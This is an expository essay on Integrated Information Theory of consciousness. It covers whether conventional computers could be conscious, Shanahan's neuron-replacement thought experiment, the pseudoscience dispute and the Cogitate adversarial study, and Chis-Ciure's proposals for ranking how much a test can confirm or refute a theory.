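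Findlay and colleagues tested whether the program makes a difference by giving the computer another four-unit target to simulate. This one follows Rule 110, which updates each cell from its own state and its two neighbours'. The new target had a very different cause-effect structure from the first, but the computer's structures stayed simple and much the same. This supports ignoring software better than the ocean analogy does, because it shows that, in this model, a new program hardly changes the causal structure that IIT measures.

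Marshall and colleagues report that the computer also fails to reproduce the target's structure when whole registers or processing units are treated as single units, because the units that IIT picks out don't line up with the steps of the simulation, and the bottlenecks remain. This addresses the objection that the analysis looks at the computer too closely. They add that enlarging the computer until it could simulate any system would not remove the features that fragment it.

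That extrapolation is plausible for larger machines of the same design. But 117 units are very few compared with the billions of transistors on a modern chip, and chips that run AI do much of their work in parallel. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to classical von Neumann designs. They hold that the functions an AI system performs don't make it conscious, and that it "remains to be studied" whether any AI systems are conscious because of their physical causal structure.

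The contrast between the target and the computer also depends on the choice of formula. Both repeat the same sequence indefinitely, which suggests that they are deterministic. If so, the four-unit target would score zero under the 2025 formula, as the exact copying pair does. Marshall and colleagues propose to add randomness to both systems in future work. Until someone does this, the contrast holds only for the 2023 formula.

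They also plan to analyse a neuromorphic computer, and they are less confident about the result than Ellia and Chis-Ciure's conditional might suggest. The chip might have hardly any cause-effect structure, a rich one that matches the system it simulates, or a rich one unrelated to that system. In the last case, IIT would imply that the machine has experiences but that its reports about them are wrong.

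Researchers can read a machine's transition probabilities off its design, which they can't do with a brain. But the bottlenecks that keep Φ low in a conventional computer also make Φ easier to calculate, and neuromorphic chips lack those bottlenecks. So Φ is hardest to calculate for the machines that IIT's supporters consider the best candidates for consciousness. Mallatt's article reports Chis-Ciure's suggestion that a quantity that can be computed faster might serve as a proxy for φ in systems of intermediate complexity.

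### Replacing a brain with software

Functionalists reject this approach because they think a faithful simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, argues for their view with a thought experiment adapted from Chalmers. Tiny robots enter Tononi's brain without his knowledge and replace his neurons one at a time. Each robot sends its neuron's inputs to an external computer, which calculates what the neuron would have done, and the robot passes on the result. As the robots replace more neurons, software also replaces the connections between them, but Tononi's behaviour never changes.

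His consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist. Shanahan thinks Tononi and Koch are committed to gradual fading, since Φ would fall as the physical feedback disappeared. But IIT doesn't guarantee a smooth decline, because the borders of the complex could shift abruptly. Either way, the large complex is gone by the end, and "Twin Tononi" still insists he is conscious and defends IIT.

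Someone then shows him a scan of his own head. He can't reasonably reject the evidence, and he won't deny that he is conscious, so he gives up his opposition to functionalism. The original Tononi would have to tell him that he is wrong about his own experience.

Shanahan adds a harsher version in which the twin is tortured and the biological neurons then take over again with all his memories. IIT implies that nobody felt any pain. Shanahan offers Tononi $10,000 to repeat the procedure with the memories erased before the switch back, and predicts that no supporter of IIT would accept.

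A supporter of IIT can accept part of the story. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as people are if its causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. A person whose neurons were replaced by chips with the same physical connections could therefore keep their experience. Shanahan includes the external computer to block this reply, so in his version the supporter must say that the twin feels nothing.

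The $10,000 offer isn't a strong reason to abandon that position. Someone who is 95 percent sure of IIT should still refuse the money if being wrong means torture. The refusal is evidence of doubt about the theory, but a theory can be true even if its supporters doubt it.

Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Tononi is certain that he is conscious, but he hasn't measured his own Φ. His twin makes the same claim through a matching chain of causes, and Φ appears to play no part in either chain. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) offers a basis for a reply. It argues that the computer as a whole is an aggregate of "dust" that doesn't exist for itself, and that what doesn't exist can't cause anything. The complex in Tononi's brain would then cause his claim, while nothing comparable would cause the twin's.

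In reply to a related argument, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) also argues that healthy adults can validate their reports through their own experience, while a substituted system can't. This is true if IIT is true, but the twin would also claim that it can validate its reports this way.

Shanahan, who isn't trying to prove functionalism, admits that functionalists have the same problem, since people don't have inner access to the functional organisation of their brains either. He thinks people should wait until they meet human-level AI and then decide how to regard it by investigating and interacting with it. A supporter of IIT can't accept that method, because IIT implies that a conventional computer could pass any test of interaction without having a unified experience.

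### Whether machines could decide between theories

Ellia and Chis-Ciure hope that machine consciousness could one day help researchers choose between IIT and neurobiological naturalism, since the two make contradictory predictions. If engineers built a neuromorphic chip that satisfied every postulate of IIT, the theory would predict that the chip is conscious, and Feinberg would predict that it isn't. Calculating Φ wouldn't settle the disagreement, because only someone who already accepts IIT takes Φ as proof of experience. Checking whether the chip is alive and has the special features likewise assumes neurobiological naturalism. Asking the chip whether it is conscious would rely on behaviour, which is not sufficient evidence under IIT.

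The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests for AI consciousness. One of them, the Chip Test, might seem to avoid this circle. Surgeons replace part of a person's brain with a chip, and the person says whether anything is missing from their experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, find her tests promising but flawed. One difficulty, which Shanahan's story illustrates, is that if the chip does everything the neurons did, the person will report no change, whether or not their experience has changed.

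Marshall and colleagues suggest testing IIT in people first and then extending it to machines, with only as much confidence as the human evidence allows. The choice of theory would then come before the verdict on machines, which reverses the order Ellia and Chis-Ciure had in mind. This approach also can't settle the dispute, because every human subject is alive, so no experiment on people can separate the effect of being alive from that of having the right causal structure. Such experiments could refute IIT's claims about the brain, but they couldn't show that a non-living thing with the same structure would feel anything.

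For reasons like these, McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both the biological and the functional camps overestimate what the evidence shows. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel predicts that people will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious. IIT and neurobiological naturalism do contradict each other, but for now machines can't provide the test that Ellia and Chis-Ciure hoped for.

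### Later papers on substrates

Chis-Ciure's later work extends to living systems without neurons. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure intelligence by how efficiently a system searches for a solution:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching a goal by a random walk, and τ_agent is the expected cost of the system's own way of reaching it. A K of 2 means the random walk has 100 times the expected cost. They model an amoeba that follows a chemical signal and a flatworm that regrows its head after exposure to barium. Under assumptions meant to underestimate intelligence, the organisms are from 200 to a sextillion times more efficient than a random walk, a K of about 2.3 to 21.

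K measures intelligence, and Chis-Ciure and Levin state that they make no claims about consciousness. They do note that most of the mechanisms and behaviours people rely on when they attribute minds to creatures with brains also occur elsewhere in the body. They write that, to whatever extent consciousness tracks these features, people should take seriously the possibility that it exists outside brains too.

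Neither theory in the 2022 comparison accepts that condition as it stands. Feinberg and Mallatt require neurons, and IIT requires integrated causal power, which successful problem-solving cannot establish. A computer program could have a very high K while the machine running it had a φ_s of zero. The paper is about biology and doesn't assess AI systems for consciousness. AI comes up in its account of problem spaces, a framework that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first developed for human and artificial problem-solving.

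In a 2026 paper, *Recurrency as a Common Denominator for Consciousness Theories*, Zheng, Chis-Ciure and others argue that every theory of consciousness tacitly relies on feedback loops. They link feedback within cells to the state of consciousness, feedback between neighbouring brain areas to the content of experience, feedback across the whole brain to a person's ability to use that content, and "lateral" feedback to the similarity between experiences. The abstract doesn't mention AI.

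The paper is more optimistic about common ground than the 2022 comparison, but the two are compatible. Feinberg, Mallatt and Tononi could all agree that feedback is necessary and still disagree about whether consciousness is fundamental or requires life. Whether a machine has the necessary feedback depends largely on what kind counts. Zheng and colleagues include both functional and architectural recurrency, and a program can have functional loops on almost any hardware. Under IIT, only physical loops count, and even they aren't sufficient. The 117-unit computer has them but still breaks up into 24 complexes.

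## Whether experiments can test the theory

In June 2023, a research group called the Cogitate Consortium released the first results of a large experiment on IIT and a rival theory. That September, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment hadn't tested the fundamental parts of the theory, according to The New York Times (2025).

### The charge of pseudoscience

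Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reproduces parts of the letter. The signatories wrote that the pseudoscience label should apply until researchers can test "the theory as a whole", not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. They added that they weren't claiming IIT has no intellectual merit. However, in a survey at the field's main conference, nearly half of the respondents called IIT definitely or probably promising, according to Nautilus.

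The critics explain their reasons at more length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They argue that nobody can test the theory's core claims even in principle, because calculating Φ for a brain would mean examining it at every scale, from the quantum level to whole regions and from nanoseconds to days. They also object that IIT attributes consciousness to simple grids of logic gates, even inactive ones. Such consciousness would have no observable consequences, so they compare the claim to saying that the grids have souls. They accept that IIT-inspired research on the complexity of brain activity is scientific, but deny that it tests the theory.

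The best-known example of that research is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the brain's electrical response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, as IIT predicts. But as Barrett and colleagues argue, this supports weak IIT as much as strong IIT, and other theories can arguably explain it too. The measures researchers have computed so far are proxies for Φ, not approximations of it.

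This evidence doesn't show that the theory is untestable in principle. Researchers can, for example, work out IIT's account of spatial experience for a simple grid without calculating Φ. Chis-Ciure and colleagues cite some experimental support for IIT's predictions about sideways connections in the visual system. These findings don't establish that experience is a cause-effect structure, but the experiments could have produced evidence against the theory.

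Twenty-two supporters of IIT replied to the critics in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the theory accounts for experience in "objective, testable terms", and they see the accusation as a symptom of a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs. Gomez-Marin and Seth examine the charge critically in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025) and look for positive lessons from the dispute.

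Ellia co-wrote the supporters' reply. Chis-Ciure didn't co-write either the critique or the reply. His 2026 chapter cites the critics for a narrower point, that the usual proxies measure something other than Φ.

### The unfolding argument

An older objection would apply even if someone could calculate Φ for a brain. Adrien Doerig, who later contributed to the critics' article, published it with colleagues in 2019. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (2024) describes it as an apparent reduction of IIT's central identity to absurdity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

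1. Scientists find out what other people experience from what those people say and do.
2. For any network with feedback, there could be a network without feedback that turns the same inputs into the same outputs.
3. According to IIT, the network with feedback can be conscious and the other one can't.
4. The two behave identically, so no experiment that relies on behaviour could confirm this difference.

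Doerig and his colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or outside science.

A very small network illustrates the second step. If a unit flips its state whenever it receives a signal, its state after three time steps shows whether the number of signals was odd or even. The unit must retain its state, which is a form of feedback. Three units in a row can do the same job if each combines one incoming signal with the previous unit's result and passes on the answer. Nothing flows backwards along the row, so its φ_s is zero. The row works for only three steps, and a longer input needs more units, but the same method applies to larger networks.

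Supporters of IIT accept that the unfolded network would not be conscious, and deny that identical behaviour must be equally good evidence of experience. They would test the theory on people, who know that they are conscious, and extend the results to the network by inference, as they would to machines.

This answer is enough to keep research on human brains scientific, since an experiment can show that a person's experience doesn't match the predicted structure. It doesn't help much with the universal claim. In a human brain, the causal structure and the functions it carries out normally change together, so the data don't show which one matters.

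Other theories of consciousness share this difficulty. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) points out that all research of this kind assumes that certain behaviours accurately reflect consciousness, which scientists currently cannot test. Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff likewise treat this as a problem for the field. They note that other critics have questioned whether most theories of consciousness are falsifiable, because nobody has settled how to explain a subjective phenomenon objectively.

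### What the Cogitate study found

The experiment that preceded the letter was an adversarial collaboration between supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). According to GNWT, a person becomes conscious of something when a network of neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. The broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. IIT's supporters expect the main complex to lie towards the back of the brain, in a posterior "hot zone".

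Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the full results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Proponents of the two theories agreed on the predictions and the criteria for passing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, so only some of the images were relevant to the task.

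The teams used functional MRI with 120 participants and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, with 102. The other 34 participants had epilepsy and had electrodes inside their skulls. For MRI and MEG, the teams developed their analyses on a third of the usable data and tested the predictions on the rest.

| Prediction | IIT | GNWT | Result |
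|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where the brain holds the content of an experience | Mostly at the back, with the front adding nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | Category was readable in both places, but orientation mainly at the back |
| 2. How the brain maintains it | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; no second ignition |
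| 3. Which areas connect | Sustained synchrony within the back of the brain | Brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects | Neither theory passed on the agreed measure |

The results for the second prediction fit IIT better than GNWT. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, which was enough to count as a pass for IIT. However, information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, although participants could still see the face. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts that GNWT predicted. Low sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere responded when they vanished.

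Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes from this that measurement is a bigger problem for the field than vague theories. The argument over the third prediction supports that conclusion.

### Twelve electrodes

IIT's third prediction was that areas responding to faces or objects would stay synchronized with V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, from 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared until it disappeared. The agreed measure was pairwise phase consistency, which measures whether the rhythms in two places keep a steady timing relative to each other.

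Some synchrony occurred, but it was early, lasted less than 0.75 seconds and appeared only at low frequencies. Both areas reacting to the same picture at the same moment could explain most of it. GNWT's prediction also failed, because the electrodes showed no such synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. The teams then tried a measure based on signal strength and found prefrontal connections that fitted GNWT. They added this analysis after the agreed one had failed, so it is only exploratory.

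All sides accept that IIT failed the registered test. Three of its proponents, Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi, argue that the data were not good enough to show that the synchrony is absent. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The teams had also relaxed a rule that limited the analysis to sites with sustained activity. The proponents add that the MEG analysis mixed active and suppressed tissue, and that the synchrony might exist at lower frequencies than the analysis emphasised.

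The complaint about the relaxed rule is weak, since Ferrante and colleagues got similar results when they used only active electrodes. The complaint about coverage is stronger. The electrode results were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as probable without synchrony as with it, and a ratio of 1.15 is hardly evidence. The MEG ratios were all above 3, but MEG locates activity less precisely. IIT therefore failed a prediction that its supporters had approved, but the study didn't give strong evidence that the predicted synchrony doesn't exist.

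The dispute over frequency could have been avoided if the researchers had settled in advance whether synchrony at a lower frequency would count as a success. Chis-Ciure found that the registered pass criteria didn't require fast "gamma" rhythms, while the published article and IIT's proponents both described the prediction as being about gamma. One part of the registration also required the effect for all durations, while another part left out the half-second trials.

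### Ranking measures by what failure would cost

Ferrante and colleagues called for a formal framework that accounts for how central each prediction is to its theory. Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff had already proposed a way to rank centrality in 2024, the Measure Centrality Index (MCI). The index ranks a measurement by how much a theory would have to change if a prediction about that measurement failed. Melloni is also an author of the Cogitate study.

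| Level | What a failed prediction would require | Example for IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | No change | Variation in the brain's response from trial to trial, which is at most peripheral |
| Peripheral | Adjustments that leave the main principles alone | Mutual information, the information that two brain signals share |
| Mantle | Substantial revision, though the basic framework can survive | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
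| Core | Possibly a new theory | None of the measures they compared |

Lempel-Ziv complexity is high when a signal contains many different patterns and is therefore hard to compress. The perturbational complexity index uses it to analyse the brain's response to the magnetic pulse. Chis-Ciure and colleagues place it in IIT's mantle because it reflects only two of the five postulates, information and integration. If complexity did not rise with consciousness, IIT would need serious revision, but its supporters could keep the central identity.

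The same measure can distinguish between rival theories. On their reading, IIT predicts that complexity will rise within 300 milliseconds of a stimulus, while GNWT predicts a rise between 300 and 600 milliseconds. Northoff's own theory, which explains consciousness by how the brain organises its activity in time and space, predicts that complexity will fall.

They also assign activity in the posterior "hot zone" to IIT's mantle, so a failed prediction about that region could be serious without threatening the core. Their survey gives the critics some support too. Φ would be the obvious core measure, but in practice researchers can calculate it only for systems of about 10 to 12 elements.

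The rankings depend on who makes them. Under the proposal, a theory's supporters rank the measures first and outside experts review the result, with anonymous rounds of voting if they disagree. Supporters have a reason to classify risky measures as peripheral. The 2024 index also covers only failed predictions, so it doesn't stop anyone from exaggerating a successful one.

### The ratchet and the Reach Principle

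In his November 2026 chapter *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure describes a problem he calls the "one-way evidential ratchet". Supporters credit the whole theory when a prediction succeeds, but blame an electrode, a frequency band or a statistical method when one fails, so the theory's reputation can only rise.

His example comes from the Cogitate study. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of GNWT, wrote that the experiment couldn't test Φ or the rest of IIT's mathematics. He made no such reservation about GNWT. He took the prefrontal activity as confirming GNWT and attributed the results against it to limited electrode coverage and coarse signals.

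Chis-Ciure's remedy is the Reach Principle, under which a successful test supports a theory only as deeply as a failed one would have counted against it. Suppose a team announces that success will support IIT's mathematics, but that failure will show only that the proxy for Φ was poor. Under the principle, success would then support at most the proxy.

To apply the principle, researchers must specify before seeing the data which part of the theory each result would support or count against, which failure matches which success, and what background assumptions both sides accept. They must also specify how good the data have to be. MCI 2.0, the new version of the index, is a table with a row for every possible outcome. Each row lists what that outcome would count against and what the theory's proponents have agreed to change if it occurs.

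Chis-Ciure applies this to the third Cogitate prediction and finds that the test concerned only each theory's implementation (its proposal about which brain areas and signals matter), not its core. If the data were adequate, the failure counts only against IIT's proposal about posterior connections. If Boly, Koch and Tononi are right about the data, it doesn't count even against that. But if the prediction had succeeded, the registration would not have prevented IIT's supporters from claiming support for the entire theory.

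This is partly in line with the open letter, whose signatories complained that the experiment did not test IIT's core claims. But it did not test GNWT's core claims either, so the lack of a test can't be what makes IIT unscientific. To justify that label, the critics need their stronger claim that IIT's core could never be tested.

### Why a test that can't hurt a theory can't help it

Chis-Ciure bases the principle partly on a result in probability theory that he calls the No-Free-Confirmation Lemma. If a result E is more probable under a theory K than under its rival H, the absence of E must be less probable under K, because the probabilities under each theory add up to 1:

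P(E | K) > P(E | H) implies P(not E | K) < P(not E | H)

Suppose someone considers a theory and its rival equally likely, and the theory gives a particular result a probability of 0.8 while the rival gives it 0.5.

| Outcome | Probability under the theory | Probability under the rival | Difference | Confidence in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result appears | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 / 1.3, about 62% |
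| Result doesn't appear | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 / 0.7, about 29% |

The differences add up to zero however many outcomes there are. If both theories gave the result a probability of 0.8, confidence would stay at 50% whether or not the result occurred.

The lemma proves less than the principle requires. It shows that an unfavourable outcome exists, but not that anyone could recognise it or has instruments to detect it. It also applies only when both sides have assigned probabilities to the outcomes, and nobody has done this for the cores of IIT and GNWT. Chis-Ciure adds a norm for public claims about such theories. Anyone who credits a success to part of a theory must have named beforehand a result that would count against that part or something at least as deep. He argues that what a test is about can't depend on how it turns out. That seems right, but the norm is a rule about honest reporting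 and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### Objections and alternatives

Some philosophers of science model a theory as a hierarchy in which the core makes certain claims about the brain more probable, and those claims make certain data more probable. In such a model, it can be rational to give the core much of the credit for a success and blame something else for most of a failure. An invented case shows how:

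- The core has a 50% chance of being true.
- The claim about the brain has a 90% chance of being true if the core is true, and 30% if it isn't.
- The instrument has a 50% chance of working, whichever claims are true.
- The test succeeds only if the claim about the brain is true and the instrument works.

A success raises confidence in the core from 50% to 75%. A failure lowers it only to about 39%, while confidence in the instrument falls from 50% to about 29%. These differences can partly justify the uneven treatment that Chis-Ciure calls a ratchet.

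He accepts this. The principle doesn't require credit and blame to be equal, only that the core stand to lose something and that this risk be recorded. In the example, the core does lose something. If researchers had a complete model of this kind, he says, they could calculate where each result counts and wouldn't need his principle. His reply works, but it means a team could register an extremely improbable failure as a threat to the core and so qualify to claim support for it. The principle determines which part of a theory gains support, not how much, so readers would still have to ask how serious the risk was.

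Another approach is to work out from a theory's structure how much a result matters. Negro, Elbaz and others (2026) do something like this in *Prediction maps as a gateway to better understand and test scientific theories*. They draw a theory as a network that links each claim to the claims it depends on, and score the claims with methods that include PageRank, which rates an item by the links it receives from other important items. On their map of IIT, the third Cogitate prediction scores 0.049, the highest of any prediction about the brain. But in 2024 Negro had judged all three Cogitate predictions quite peripheral because they relied on so many extra assumptions about the brain.

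Chis-Ciure thinks both judgements can be correct. A map can show which prediction is most worth testing, but two teams using the same map could still disagree about whether a failed prediction counts against the theory or only against the method. The prediction's high score doesn't make a test of IIT's implementation a test of its core.

Chis-Ciure answers another worry, that binding commitments would prevent theories from developing, by pointing out that his rule about dated versions leaves supporters free to revise a theory whenever they like. IIT's supporters could now predict synchrony at lower frequencies, for example, but the earlier prediction would still count as a failure and they would need new data to test the new one. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi and Koch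 co-authored, sets out plans for experiments on mice and non-human primates that may soon provide such data.

By Chis-Ciure's rule, supporters can count an experiment in favour of IIT's core only if they say beforehand what result would count against it. He suggests that they could test a claim about which physical properties constitute experience, but he doesn't describe an experiment that would do so. Such an experiment is harder to design because he treats the theory's central identity as a constitutive a priori principle. His rule also implies that no single result can support the identity if none can count against it.
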